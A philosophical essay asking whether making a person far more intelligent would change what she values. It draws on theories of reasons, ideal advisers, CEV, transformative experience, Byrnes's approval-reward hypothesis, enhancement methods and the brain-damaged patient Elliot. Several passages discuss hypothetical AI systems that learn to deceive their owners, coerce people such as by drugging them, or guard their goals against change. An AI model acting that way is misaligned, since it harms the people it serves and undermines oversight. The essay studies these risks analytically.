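Williams (1981) argues in *Internal and external reasons* that a person's reasons depend on what she already cares about, once we correct for false beliefs. In his example, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Williams says the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family urges him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. On Williams's view,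 Owen has no reason to enlist if nothing he cares about would lead him to do so, however well he deliberated. Williams thinks calling him irrational for refusing is bluff.

Making Owen cleverer wouldn't change this. But for Williams, deliberation can do much more than find means. It can fit several aims into a day, or work out what would make an evening entertaining. It can settle which of two conflicting aims matters more to someone without measuring both in a common unit. Imagination can create a desire, or remove one by showing what its object would be like. Williams thought there was no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion, so his view leaves room for new final ends, as long as the path to them starts from old ones.

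A purely instrumental agent is possible on this view. Williams says that an egoist's problem isn't usually irrationality, and the same would presumably be true of someone who valued other people only as means to an unselfish goal. But his view gives no reason to expect Ana to become such a person. He counts loyalties and patterns of emotional reaction among the motives that people reason from, so her love for her father is one of her starting points. He also doesn't think that deliberating well requires her to be willing to trade off everything she values, as Weber's goal-rational agent is.

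Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), holds that a person has a reason to do what fully rational people would all want done in her circumstances, and that being fully rational includes making one's desires more coherent and unified. Suppose Ana cares about her father, then about the man in the next room of his care home, then about a stranger she reads about. She may come to want sick people in general to have company, because this wider concern makes sense of the others. Reasoning would then have given her a new final end.

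Smith thinks people who reasoned like this for long enough would come to have the same desires, whatever desires they began with. His evidence is that moral argument often produces agreement. He would say that a successful criminal who wants wealth no matter how much it harms others is making a rational mistake, and so a fully rational agent couldn't be purely instrumental in the way the criminal is.

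But the pressure towards unity could also work against Ana's attachments. The most unified set of desires contains a single desire, with everything else as a means to it. Elster's benevolent donor would have desires of this kind if he were also willing to abandon any friend to raise the total good slightly. Ana could make her own desires more coherent by widening her concern for her father, or by deciding that her special concern for him is an anomaly and dropping it. Smith's account needs some further reason to prefer the first. The pressure towards unity seems a more plausible route from better reasoning to a purely instrumental attitude than any argument that love is a mistake, because clever people tend to like tidy principles.

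Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, questions whether instrumental reason could be the whole of reason. Almost everyone accepts that a person ought to take the means to her ends, but Korsgaard argues that this requirement could not exist unless reason also required some ends. Suppose Ana intends to mark essays, gets bored and watches a film. If her end is whatever she most wants at the time, that end changed when she turned on the television, and she broke no rule. To say that she failed, we need to say that she had a reason to mark the essays that outlasted her wish to mark them.

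Korsgaard bases both instrumental and moral requirements on autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself by principles. If she is right, a purely instrumental agent isn't fully rational. Such an agent could still exist, and a paperclip maximiser would be just as dangerous if it were effective but had no reason to make paperclips. Korsgaard would also need a further Kantian argument to show that the required ends include other people. Ana could already govern herself by principles before her enhancement, so it isn't obvious that more memory and foresight would change what she is committed to.

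Stephen Finlay replies in *Against All Reason* that there may be no general requirement to take the means to one's ends. People would have to be able to violate such a requirement, and it would have to be reasonable to expect them to meet it. He argues that no interpretation, including Korsgaard's, satisfies both conditions. Without that requirement, Korsgaard's argument for required ends lacks its starting premise.

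### Fitting every life into one mind

All these views assume that the idea of a fully informed person is coherent. David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted this, and Don Loeb raised related doubts about full-information theories at about the same time. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, gives the example of a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. A person must become a certain sort of person to appreciate either life from the inside. Rosati argues that an adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she would have no character of her own from which to prefer one.

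Sobel considers whether the adviser could live the lives one after another, with amnesia in between so that no life affects how she experiences the next, and regain all her memories at the end. As crazy88 and the co-author summarise his objections, remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it. Suddenly regaining the memories of so many lives might also drive her mad. Even if she stayed sane, her outlook would keep changing, so Ana would have a different adviser for each moment, and they might disagree.

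Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also suggests requiring the adviser to know everything the person is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. This requirement is closer to what a real enhancement could achieve, but under it we can no longer hope that enough information would free Ana from every particular point of view. If the objection is right, she would still judge her options as some particular kind of person, and extra intelligence wouldn't settle which kind.

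Sobel later defended part of the approach. David Enoch had asked why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should prefer improved desires to actual ones. He pointed out that cleaning a watch makes it more accurate only because the time doesn't depend on the watch. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) answers that information gives a person a truer idea of what she is choosing. When someone tests which ice cream she likes best, she cleans her palate between flavours to taste each one properly, and nobody has to decide beforehand which flavour ought to win. This answer works best when the person stays much the same between tastings, and Rosati denies that she would if she were sampling whole lives.

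Ana might also be unmoved by an adviser's advice. Norlin describes Rosati's example of a woman who hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand the harm, and having it makes the adviser want her to stop. But the woman has no empathy, so she may care as little about this as someone who hates chocolate cares about the wishes of an imaginary self who loves it. Shemmer reports that Rosati wasn't sure how strong this objection was, since the adviser could still have authority if she addressed the worries that made the person seek advice. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers another of Rosati's arguments by saying that a person's ideals about who to become are part of her present motives, so an adviser can take them into account.

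The adviser may not care about Ana either. Shemmer points out that perfect instrumental rationality ensures only that the adviser serves her own goals. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, his wish is little evidence of what is good for the neighbour. We could stipulate that the adviser is benevolent, but that would make the definition circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory was supposed to define what is good for someone. Assuming benevolence in order to predict how an enhanced person will behave isn't circular, but it is a further assumption, because neither her information nor her logic guarantees it.

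Sobel's last objection is that the adviser might pity Ana so much that she would think Ana better off dead. A person might feel something similar about her own life after an accident that damaged her mind, judging it by how far she had fallen instead of by what it was like. Such pity would distort the advice even if the adviser wished Ana well.

In another of Shemmer's examples, a person's fully informed self converts to a religion. The information permits the conversion but doesn't require it, so it would be unreasonable for the actual person to convert too, even knowing that the fully informed self wanted this. An enhanced agent could similarly acquire a new final end that was consistent with everything it knew but that its reasoning hadn't produced.

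### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky applied the idea of the ideal adviser to artificial intelligence. A superintelligent machine that did exactly what people asked might hand the man the glass of bleach he asked for. Yudkowsky proposed that it instead follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. The machine would act on those wishes where they converged.

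A long comment under the LessWrong essay explains how this might work. The machine builds a model that predicts a person's decisions, then separates the person's values from their beliefs. It replaces those beliefs with its own more accurate ones and runs the model again. In the man's case, the model keeps his desire for water but adds the fact that there is bleach in the glass, so it predicts that he would choose a different glass. The commenter wants a procedure because a programmer can't do much with an instruction such as "make good moves" in chess, but can start approximating good moves once there is a definition that a computer could in principle check.

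The procedure assumes that a person's values can be cleanly separated from their beliefs. This is possible in the water and bleach example, but not for the monk's wish to do God's will, or for Ana's wish to look after her father once she doubts that he is still the same person. The commenter accepts that a model of human decisions would be messy and that it would be hard to get coherent advice from it.

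In Yudkowsky's definition, only knowing more and thinking faster are cognitive enhancements. The people in the extrapolation also become more like their own ideals and spend longer growing up together, so he didn't rely on knowledge and speed alone to give them good wishes. The definition allows for disagreement, but the machine has little to act on unless many people agree. If Smith is right about convergence, there should be plenty of agreement. If ends depend on starting points as much as Williams thinks, there may be much less.

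According to the essay, the proposal has an easier job than the philosophical theories, because Railton needed a definition of a person's good that was right in every case, while the machine needs only a reasonably accurate way of finding out what people value. The essay suggests simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade with one another in a kind of parliament. The conflicting advisers could then reach a decision without any of them needing amnesia. But no member would have lived all the lives under discussion, most members of a badly chosen parliament might be insane, and the members might still pity the original person.

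### Choosing an enhancement one can't imagine

A real person has no such adviser when deciding whether to be enhanced. In *Rationality and Cognitive Enhancement*, Vukov (2021) argues that it is therefore never rational to choose massive cognitive enhancement for oneself. He draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014). *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* (Lyreskog and McKeown 2022) describes Paul's distinction between two kinds of transformation. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she couldn't have learned without having it, such as what red looks like to someone who has never seen colour. It is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences or what it is like to be her. Paul's best-known example, having a first child, is usually both.

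Vukov argues that a person cannot rationally choose massive enhancement for herself. She can base her decision on what enhanced life would be like, but she can't know that beforehand. If she instead bases it on other outcomes, such as the discoveries she would make, she ignores what that life would be like, which ought to count. He concludes that choosing massive enhancement for someone else, such as a child, could be rational or moral but not both.

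The second half of the dilemma seems weaker. Suppose Ana could have a massive enhancement that was certain to let her find a treatment for dementia. She values the treatment at 100, and although she can't imagine enhanced life, she is confident that it would be no worse for her than −60. Even taking the experience into account, she does better by accepting, whatever the experience is like. Vukov could answer that her confidence is unjustified, because a life she can't imagine might be worse than anything she can imagine. But that would also make it irrational to choose any other life she couldn't imagine, however much good the choice did.

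Lyreskog and McKeown conclude that some enhancements may be impossible to choose rationally, which is a more limited claim than Vukov's. They call a choice rational if a person makes it because she expects it to be best by her own values. They don't think this is grounds for a ban, since people are free to become parents, which is also a transformative experience. They also allow that someone could rationally choose a transformative experience to find out what it is like, and Ana might want to do that.

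Refusing raises a similar problem. Lyreskog and McKeown suggest that a person can rationally stay as she is because she knows what that is like, but they acknowledge that someone could object that she is comparing something familiar with something she can't assess. McDonald (2022) argues in *The Prudential Rationality of Radical Cognitive Enhancement* that small enhancements serve a person's interests while radical ones are likely to undermine them, partly by damaging her relationships. She could foresee that damage without knowing how enhanced life feels. If foreseeable losses can justify refusing enhancement, large enough foreseeable gains could presumably justify accepting it.

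None of this shows that enhancement would change what Ana wants. Her preferences could stay the same even if she can't predict them. Lyreskog and McKeown compare a person with an IQ of 500 to the first astronauts, since nobody can yet report what such a mind is like. Many astronauts say that seeing the Earth from space left them more attached to it and to humanity, but Buzz Aldrin found no project worth his effort after coming home and struggled with alcoholism for years. These reports come from a few people whose intelligence hadn't changed, but they suggest that it can be hard to tell beforehand whether a profound experience will strengthen someone's attachments or leave her with none that motivate her.

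The argument also applies only to enhancements that come all at once. Ana might reach the same point through fifty small improvements, each close enough to her present state for her to imagine it fairly well. Every choice could be rational by Vukov's standard, but her ends could still drift over the series, as Gandhi's did with the pills.

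## A human mind made far more intelligent with its emotions kept

Philosophers who imagine Ana's ideal adviser can stipulate which of her feelings the adviser keeps. But a real person reasons and feels with the same brain, so changing one capacity may affect the other.

Bostrom discusses this case as "augmentation" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Augmentation starts with a being whose motives are already acceptable and makes it smarter, whereas other ways of giving a powerful AI good motives require someone to design or specify them. *Superintelligence 14*, a LessWrong reading group's summary of the chapter, gives the example of a brain emulation, a program that reproduces a particular person's brain in enough detail to think as that person does. An emulation would probably have human desires, "at least at the start".

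Readers in the group gave reasons for that qualification. One pointed out that brain injuries can change a person's character dramatically, and feared that extra abilities could also destabilise an emulated person's self-control. Another thought that small imperfections in the simulation would add up. The comparison with brain injury is weak evidence, because an injury destroys tissue and a good enhancement need not. But brain injuries do show that decent motives depend on a brain working in a particular way.

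The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. He would like better-than-human researchers to work on making advanced AI safe. Building them as AIs probably requires some success in giving machines human-like values, whereas enhanced humans might have those values by default. Carlsmith and Bostrom largely agree about the values an enhanced person would start with, but how long she would keep them remains an open question.

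### From the first minute to the millionth

People on LessWrong argued about this in 2013, using the example of an emulated person. One participant expected the emulation to want roughly what the original wanted, so an altruist would still be an altruist. Another accepted this for the first minute but not for the 999,999th, nearly two years later. Altruism might depend on the brain's capacity for empathy, which might fail in someone who could no longer relate to ordinary humans. This participant would make protecting their values the first task after waking, but expected a race against time because evolution has left the brain's workings tangled. Protecting values is easier for the agents in Everitt and colleagues' model, since each has a utility function it can leave unchanged.

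A third participant distinguished copying a mind from enhancing it. They saw no reason why running on a computer would stop them from wanting people not to suffer. But if their intelligence doubled overnight, they expected to have radically different values within hours, and after a tenfold increase, they expected to have values they couldn't now comprehend. They doubted that their values and intelligence were separate parts of their brain, though they thought a bigger short-term memory might be harmless. This view is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which only concerns what minds are possible.

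One of the others was sure that concern for humanity would disappear. They compared the enhanced person's situation to a party that nobody can leave, where the guests' conversation is completely predictable. They said they neither loved nor hated individual insects, and that a vastly enhanced mind would regard humans the same way. They added that, of all the things such a mind could value, it was unlikely to value ordinary humans.

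That last argument works only if the new values have nothing to do with the old ones, but an enhanced person doesn't pick her values at random. The comparison with insects is also incomplete, because no human has ever been an insect. The third participant thought that someone who remembered being one would care about insects much more than people do now. They also pointed out that adults generally don't want newborn babies to suffer, although babies are far less intelligent, and that some people treasure a childhood blanket.

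Another participant had loved alphabet blocks as a small child but now ignored them, being able to picture all the interesting arrangements. Someone replied that they didn't value people for being interesting. Hume's test helps show which attachments are at risk. If Ana enjoys a colleague's company only because his remarks surprise her, the friendship will end when she can predict them. Her attachment to her father seems safer, because she still visits him every Sunday even though he probably already repeats himself.

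### Why clever people are not already ruthless

People can plan careers and wars years ahead, yet most don't treat their neighbours merely as tools. Perhaps they aren't intelligent or reflective enough to see everything their goals would justify. If so, Ana's kindness and honesty are shortcuts she uses because she can't work out what would best serve her goals in each case, and enhancement should make her more ruthless.

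Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make brain-like AI safe, rejects this explanation. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (Byrnes 2025), he argues that most people have a social drive that restrains them. He expects future AIs to be ruthless because he thinks they will probably lack this drive.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes 2026), Byrnes argues that searching for whatever actions will achieve a goal makes even innocent-sounding goals dangerous. "It's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying", and wanting someone to be happy could lead to drugging them by force. He thinks human brains also do this kind of planning, and that people used it to invent science and industry with the same brain design they had in the Pleistocene. Enhancement would presumably give Ana more of it. On his account, evolution made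 humans less ruthless by also giving them social instincts.

When a commenter asked why evolution would build in a desire for approval, Byrnes answered that an ideal planner would seek approval only when it was useful. Real people, especially when they are young, often don't think to do this or can't be bothered, so those who wanted approval for its own sake did better. He compares this to pain. People who can't feel it are often careless about injuries, even though they know they will suffer for it later. So limited intelligence may explain why the drive evolved, but someone who already has it won't necessarily lose it by becoming more intelligent.

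The two explanations imply different effects of enhancement. Byrnes used to wear boots in the snow as a rule, but now that he understands the reasons for it, he sometimes goes without. If Ana's honesty is a rule of this kind, she will find more and more exceptions as her reasoning improves. If it is more like an appetite, learning why it evolved won't remove it, just as studying nutrition wouldn't stop her feeling hungry.

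### How approval reward works

Byrnes uses the term "approval reward" for a hypothesised brain signal that makes people feel good when others approve of them, or when they imagine that others would. He describes the brain as learning from dozens of innate rewards, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. He suggests that approval reward comes from small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that also helps control hunger.

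The signal is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. When Ana talks to a friend, she feels good if the friend seems pleased with her and bad if the friend seems displeased. She comes to want the friend to like her and what she does.

This then generalises to people who aren't there, so Ana feels a similar reward when she imagines what her friend, or someone she admires, would think of her. Byrnes thinks this probably happens thousands of times a day.

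The signal responds to what Ana thinks and intends as well as what she does, because her reward system, unlike her friends, has access to her thoughts. An admirable intention therefore feels good as soon as she has it, which is how Byrnes explains pride, and a shameful one feels bad even if nobody will ever find out. He contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices it following a rule. Byrnes expects such a robot to learn to want to be noticed following the rule, and to be willing to deceive its owner.

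Byrnes uses pride to explain how people carry out long plans. An 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor in 15 years may take a chemistry class now. She has never been a doctor, so she can't have learned from experience that it is rewarding. Byrnes thinks she takes the class because working towards medicine makes her proud immediately. Similarly, someone who saves for three months to buy a car gives up some pleasures but immediately gets another from telling friends about the plan or imagining telling them.

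Byrnes thinks people are so used to this that a plan without immediate approval makes them suspicious. If someone takes a highly paid job in order to give the money to charity, outsiders often assume that the person really wants the money and status. This assumption has become less common over the past decade, which he attributes to the growth of a community that admires such choices.

Approval reward also affects which desires a person wants to have. Byrnes accepts that an AI without approval reward would protect its goals, as in the argument from Gandhi's pill, but he thinks people mostly want to have the desires that would impress their friends and idols. If Ana's friends admire people who grow and change their minds, she will welcome changes in her own values, including the kind of moral learning that the realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model would resist.

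Approval reward therefore creates no particular motive to keep one's values fixed, though Byrnes mentions some exceptions. Other drives can create such a motive, and so can wanting to impress a real person at some future date, because that is a goal about the future. A person's values also influence whom she admires, and the imagined approval of those people can then reinforce her values and make them slightly harder to change.

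### What this predicts for Ana

If an enhancement makes Ana's plans longer and cleverer but leaves her approval reward intact, a plan to deceive her friends still feels shameful as soon as she considers it. Byrnes's account predicts that better reasoning alone won't make her ruthless.

But Ana's goals may follow those of the people she admires. She will probably go on visiting her father if her new friends prize loyalty, but if they admire people who calculate the effects of everything they do, she might become proud of having replaced her visits with a hired carer. Byrnes says that a key step in making someone more "agentic", or readier to pursue goals by unusual means, is to show them that being so will win approval. The same signal that restrains Ana could therefore make her more calculating, and it could do this to someone whose intelligence hadn't changed.

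Suppose the enhancement weakens approval reward and leaves Ana's other feelings alone. Byrnes thinks people also have a "sympathy reward", which makes them feel good when they think a friend is happy. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes 2026), he argues that a powerful agent with only this drive might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Such an agent would want people to feel good but would treat their wishes as obstacles, so it would be purely instrumental without being selfish. An enhancement that dulled Ana's pride and shame could therefore push her towards a purely instrumental attitude even if she still felt sympathy for others.

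Byrnes gives no formula for how these drives combine. As a simple illustration, suppose Ana scores each plan by taking her father's comfort, then adding the pride or subtracting the shame she feels when she considers the plan.

| Plan | Father's comfort | Pride or shame | Total | Total with pride and shame halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit him every Sunday | 5 | +4 | 9 | 7 |
| Secretly sedate him | 12 | −8 | 4 | 8 |
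| Secretly give him a much better drug | 20 | −8 | 12 | 16 |

Before her enhancement, Ana knows of only the first two plans, and she visits. Halving her pride and shame would make her sedate him. Suppose instead that her feelings stay the same and the enhancement lets her invent the better drug. That plan scores 12, so she stops visiting and drugs him. Her feelings were strong enough to rule out the earlier plan to sedate him, but not this one.

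The example assumes that Ana's shame stays at 8 however intelligent she becomes. Byrnes argues both sides of a similar assumption in a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AIs with human-like drives. The pessimist fears that a desire for some outcome will eventually outweigh the desire to be good, perhaps by leading the AI to change society's norms so gradually that no single step seems wrong. The optimist asks why the desire to be good should stay short-sighted while the rest of the mind improves. An enhanced Ana could also see more clearly what she was doing to her father and what he would once have thought of it. If her shame rose to 16, the plan would score only 4, and she would keep visiting him.

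Byrnes concludes that this failure is possible but not inevitable, and that much depends on getting the balance between the drives right. Nobody knows how enhancement would affect that balance in a person.

### When nobody could catch her

A far more intelligent Ana might also be able to lie with no chance of getting caught. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to be dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. His pessimist argues that this works only while getting caught seems at least slightly possible, so honesty holds among people of similar power but could collapse in someone much more powerful.

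His optimist replies that people also try to live up to cartoon characters, whom they can't fool or manipulate. Byrnes also notices that he worries about getting caught in a lie by people who wouldn't much mind, but is hardly bothered by annoying someone in public when he is confident he is right. So he seems to care more about being honest and correct than about avoiding disapproval. The optimist also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble while holding great power in Singapore for 30 years, though this is one debatable example and Lee's power wasn't absolute.

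Byrnes tentatively thinks that some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, depending on how the person acquired them. His example is Bob, a proud wine connoisseur. Bob may have taken up wine because people he admired loved it, or he may have loved wine first, then come to admire other people who did and become proud of being like them. Byrnes has more faith in virtues acquired the second way, because someone who learns from other people's approval may learn only to seem honest. If he is right, Ana's refusal to lie is more likely to survive if it grew out of her own dislike of confusion than if she adopted it to please her teachers.

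Byrnes once explained the second route partly by people's mistaken assumption that others share their tastes. He now leans towards an explanation that needs no false belief, though he isn't sure of the details. The difference matters for enhancement because, if Ana's pride in her honesty rested on such a mistake, she might correct it as she became more intelligent and lose the pride. Better reasoning would then have weakened her honesty without giving her any argument against it.

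### How far to trust the hypothesis

Approval reward is a hypothesis. Byrnes says the brain cells involved are hypothesised and that nobody has worked out all the details of how the signal works in people. Commenters on his essay raise several objections.

Some readers doubted that the drive for approval is innate. One suggested that it is sensible to ask what the community would approve of because the world is unpredictable. A diner might tip a waiter in a restaurant she will never visit again, and later need the waiter's help. Byrnes replies that concern for approval appears early in life, and that people can't stop caring about admiration even when they know nothing depends on it. He adds that a clever planner would follow such a rule only until it could tell when breaking it would be more useful. If that reader is right, Ana's good behaviour is more like a strategy suited to her circumstances,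 and enhancement threatens it more.

Another reader complained that if approval reward can explain saving for a car, it can explain almost anything, and did not see how its predictions differ from a rival theory's. Someone else thought making progress towards a goal feels good whether or not anyone would approve. Byrnes agrees that people have many other motives, and that someone who is hungry enough will drive to buy food even if embarrassed about it. Allowing for these motives makes his account more plausible but harder to test. Researchers could ask whether people give up long plans more readily when they have to keep them secret, but a person with a secret plan can still imagine an admiring audience.

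One commenter was angry that Byrnes treated ruthlessness as the natural state of an intelligent mind and kindness as the thing to explain. The commenter said people are also curious, become attached to particular people and places, and want to be known, not just approved of. This objection seems especially relevant to Ana, whose father forgets her visits within the hour, so she can't be going mainly for his approval. Byrnes himself thinks love, play and loneliness have their own brain circuits. If so, Ana could lose much of her concern for approval and still want to see her father, although she might become less careful about what she did to him.

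The same commenter argued that a deep understanding of other people has so far always come with empathy, which suggests that an enhanced person would have more of both. Byrnes answers that people can understand others and still hurt them. Jailers lock the doors because they know that prisoners want to escape, and torturers depend on their victims having feelings. He adds that about one person in a hundred has little compassion. This is good evidence that people can understand others without feeling compassion for them, but it doesn't show that improving someone's understanding would weaken their compassion.

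Even if the signal survives, Ana might stop caring about ordinary people's approval. One reader compared this to the way people don't choose their lunch to please birds. Another reported deliberately replacing the person whose approval they imagined with a fictional character they chose. Afterward, they said, they were prouder of selfish acts and hardly affected by the deaths of loved ones. This is a single anonymous account, but it describes how reflection could change someone's ends without brain damage. A person who understood her own mind better might do this more easily, on purpose or by accident.

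### Growing away from other people

Byrnes thinks people want someone's approval more when the thought of that person stirs them more strongly. He also says social drives can fail to operate when someone isn't paying attention to another person, or instinctively thinks of them as an automaton or as unimportant. If Ana could finish all her friends' sentences, she might start to think of them that way.

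Agar and McDonald (2017), in *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job*, argue that too much enhancement threatens people's relationships and many other things that make their lives valuable. They call extreme enhancement a transformative change, meaning one that significantly alters how much a person values her experiences or achievements. Agar elsewhere distinguishes moderate enhancement, which keeps abilities within or close to what humans can currently achieve, from radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. Agar and McDonald conclude that almost all humans have a compelling reason to refuse too much enhancement, because they would risk losing their relationships.

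In the Bible, Job loses his ten children, and God later gives him ten more. Many readers feel that the new children don't make up for the dead ones, however content Job is at the end. Ana could similarly be happy at fifty among brilliant new friends, with no regrets about the old ones. That wouldn't show she had been wrong to fear losing them.

One reply is that love can survive a large difference in intelligence. Parents love their babies, and Ana still loves her father, who has dementia and can no longer follow much of what she says. But her love for him began when she was a child and he was the more capable of the two, and they had decades together before he fell ill. She might find it much harder to form a new attachment to someone she had always been able to predict. She might also keep her affection for old friends but stop enjoying their company, as an adult can love a baby without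 finding it good company.

How much Ana loses also depends on whether she is the only one enhanced. If her friends had the same treatment, they might stay close, but her father would still be left behind. Even if she replaced all her friends, she could value the new ones for their own sake, so she wouldn't necessarily have become purely instrumental. Agar and McDonald's argument gives Ana a reason to refuse enhancement based on what she cares about now, but it doesn't imply that she would end up caring about nobody.

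### Genes, implants and emulation

Some ways of enhancing a person seem more likely than others to change her goals. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen supports human intelligence amplification, but in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (Benson-Tilsen 2025) he lists the reasons he can think of why it might increase the danger from AI. By strong amplification he means an increase of something like 30 or 50 IQ points. He says many of the arguments, as he presents them, don't match his own beliefs, though some give him pause.

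Benson-Tilsen thinks the most feasible method is reprogenetics, selecting or editing the genes of future children. He thinks that with perhaps $200 million to $1 billion, scientists could plausibly develop a strong version within five to ten years, though the children would then need time to grow up. A child enhanced this way has no earlier self whose values could drift, and she would grow up at a normal speed, with a human body and family. The enhancement could still have side effects on her motives, because Byrnes thinks genes influence adult personality partly by setting the strengths of innate drives. Carlsmith's hope that enhanced people would have human values by default is most plausible for this method. But the method also least resembles Ana's case, since a newborn has no attachments to keep or lose.

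An adult could receive a brain implant, and Benson-Tilsen says implants could in theory arrive much sooner. But an implant could alter the patient's existing attachments. One that only added short-term memory might not affect them, as the participant in the 2013 exchange suggested. An implant that changed how the brain learns or makes decisions would be riskier, because those processes are also involved in motivation.

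Emulation seems the riskiest. Byrnes expects that, even with a complete brain scan, it would be hard to get an emulation running without dangerous long-term personality changes. An emulated person might also never feel hungry or tired, and one participant in the 2013 exchange thought this alone would make her a new kind of agent. Others replied that programmers could simulate those needs, and that comfortable people rarely organise their lives around food. A more serious difference is that an emulation could repeatedly edit its own mind. Tětek and colleagues showed that small mistakes can eventually become disastrous for agents that can do this.

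Benson-Tilsen also considers that enhancement might make people more capable but no wiser. Since people can raise only what they can measure, they would probably aim at IQ. He compares this to a three-year-old suddenly gaining an adult's strength, which would be a disaster, though the child wouldn't do too much harm if it gained an adult's self-control as well. The comparison fits some enhancements better than others. Ana already has an adult's self-control, and greater foresight would help her avoid some kinds of harm. But she has had no practice in resisting temptations that she was never clever enough to face, such as telling lies that nobody could detect.

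A commenter argued that wisdom doesn't follow from intelligence, and that strategic competence has surprisingly little to do with it. The commenter first estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 (later estimates were lower), yet almost none of them work on reducing the risk from AI. This supports the conclusion only if most of these people share the goal of reducing that risk. Some may have thought about it and disagreed, and others may care more about their families or about mathematics. In that case, the figures are better evidence that intelligent people have varied goals than that they pursue them badly.

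Several of the dangers on Benson-Tilsen's list come from how other people would treat the enhanced. Society might be worse at teaching them values, noticing their mistakes or giving them peers who understand them. If others persecuted them, they might become selfish or nihilistic. People who volunteer for a controversial enhancement may already be unusually reckless, and a close-knit group of them might fail to correct one another's errors. On Byrnes's account of approval, an isolated group like this would be especially likely to develop its own values, because its members would mostly be trying to impress each other.

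Someone designing an enhancement might therefore want to fix a few of Ana's values in place, such as her horror of torture. Byrnes describes a dilemma about doing this with AIs. If no values are fixed, nobody can predict what the agent will want after its knowledge and technology change radically. Fixing some values prevents moral growth, and those values may break down when the agent comes to see the world very differently. He finds both options hard to accept, but mostly prefers to leave values open, as human societies already do, and to rely on the agent's own foresight to protect the ones that matter most to it.

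## People who kept their intellect and lost emotion, drive or concern for others

So far the enhanced person has gained intellect and kept her feelings. Neurologists and prison psychologists have studied people who kept their intellect after an injury or illness but lost much of their emotion or drive. They have also studied people whom psychologists call psychopathic, who seem to have grown up with little concern for anyone else.

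These cases bear on Ana's future only if we assume that losing feeling has much the same effect as adding thought. Someone who expects enhancement to make her cold may be assuming this. If the assumption is right, people who lose emotion and keep their intellect should become calm, far-sighted and good at getting what they want. If they get worse at getting what they want, the assumption is wrong, because feeling must have helped them choose how to get it. The cases can also show whether knowing a moral rule is enough to make someone follow it. But none of these people became cleverer, so they are only weak evidence about what enhancement would do.

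Patients who lose emotion after brain damage may also lose some cognitive abilities, even if their test scores are normal. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review comparing monkeys with humans, describes two syndromes. Damage to the outer side of the frontal lobes disturbs working memory, attention and planning. Damage to their underside and inner surface, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, blunts emotion and empathy, but it can also cause apathy and leave people unable to evaluate the future consequences of their actions. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) likewise describes the region as critical to cognition as well as emotion.

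### Elliot

The best-known patient was a businessman in his thirties, with a wife and children, who developed a tumour the size of a small orange just above the nasal cavities. Surgeons removed it along with the frontal tissue it had damaged, which included the ventromedial region on both sides and additional tissue on the right. Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio described him in 1985 as patient EVR, and Damasio calls him Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994).

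Elliot's IQ was in the superior range. He scored 100% and 95% on two memory tests that included distractions. He also did well on a card-sorting test that Damasio had predicted he would fail. Most people with frontal damage fail it because they keep using the old sorting rule after it changes.

Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver then tested Elliot's understanding of social life. One of the tests comes close to measuring instrumental reasoning directly. The examiner describes someone who moves to a new neighbourhood and ends up with many good friends, and the subject explains how it happened. Elliot performed impeccably. He also did better than the comparison group at thinking through the consequences of a temptation, such as keeping the extra money when a bank teller hands over too much. In an interview about moral dilemmas, he reasoned at an advanced level for an adult.

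His life still went badly. He needed prompting to get up and go to work. When he had a client's documents to sort, he might spend the whole day reading one of them, or a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort by date or size. He lost that job and then others. He went into business with a disreputable partner against his friends' warnings and lost all his savings. He divorced, married a woman his family disapproved of, and divorced again. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours, according to the 1985 report quoted in *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023). He would compare menus and seating plans, drive to each place to see how busy it was, and still be unable to decide.

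Damasio was slow to notice Elliot's loss of emotion because Elliot was pleasant and quietly funny. But Elliot described his own ruin with detachment, and Damasio felt that he suffered more from the story than Elliot did. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot said that subjects that used to move him strongly no longer caused any reaction.

At the end of one session, after listing many workable options, Elliot smiled and said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" His case illustrates Hume's view of reason well, because Elliot could work out what each option would lead to but still had no preference among them. Damasio suggests that Elliot's cold reasoning kept him from giving different values to different options, so they all looked much the same to him.

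Elliot still had ends. He started businesses, married and collected things (mostly junk). Messimeris and colleagues report that patients with ventromedial damage still rate winning money as pleasant. Their preferences vary more than other people's over repeated choices, but in the most careful studies they don't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Elliot seems to have kept wanting things but been unable to hold one want steady long enough to organise a week around it. He neglected his family, but he hadn't begun to treat them as a means to anything, and he neglected his own interests at least as much.

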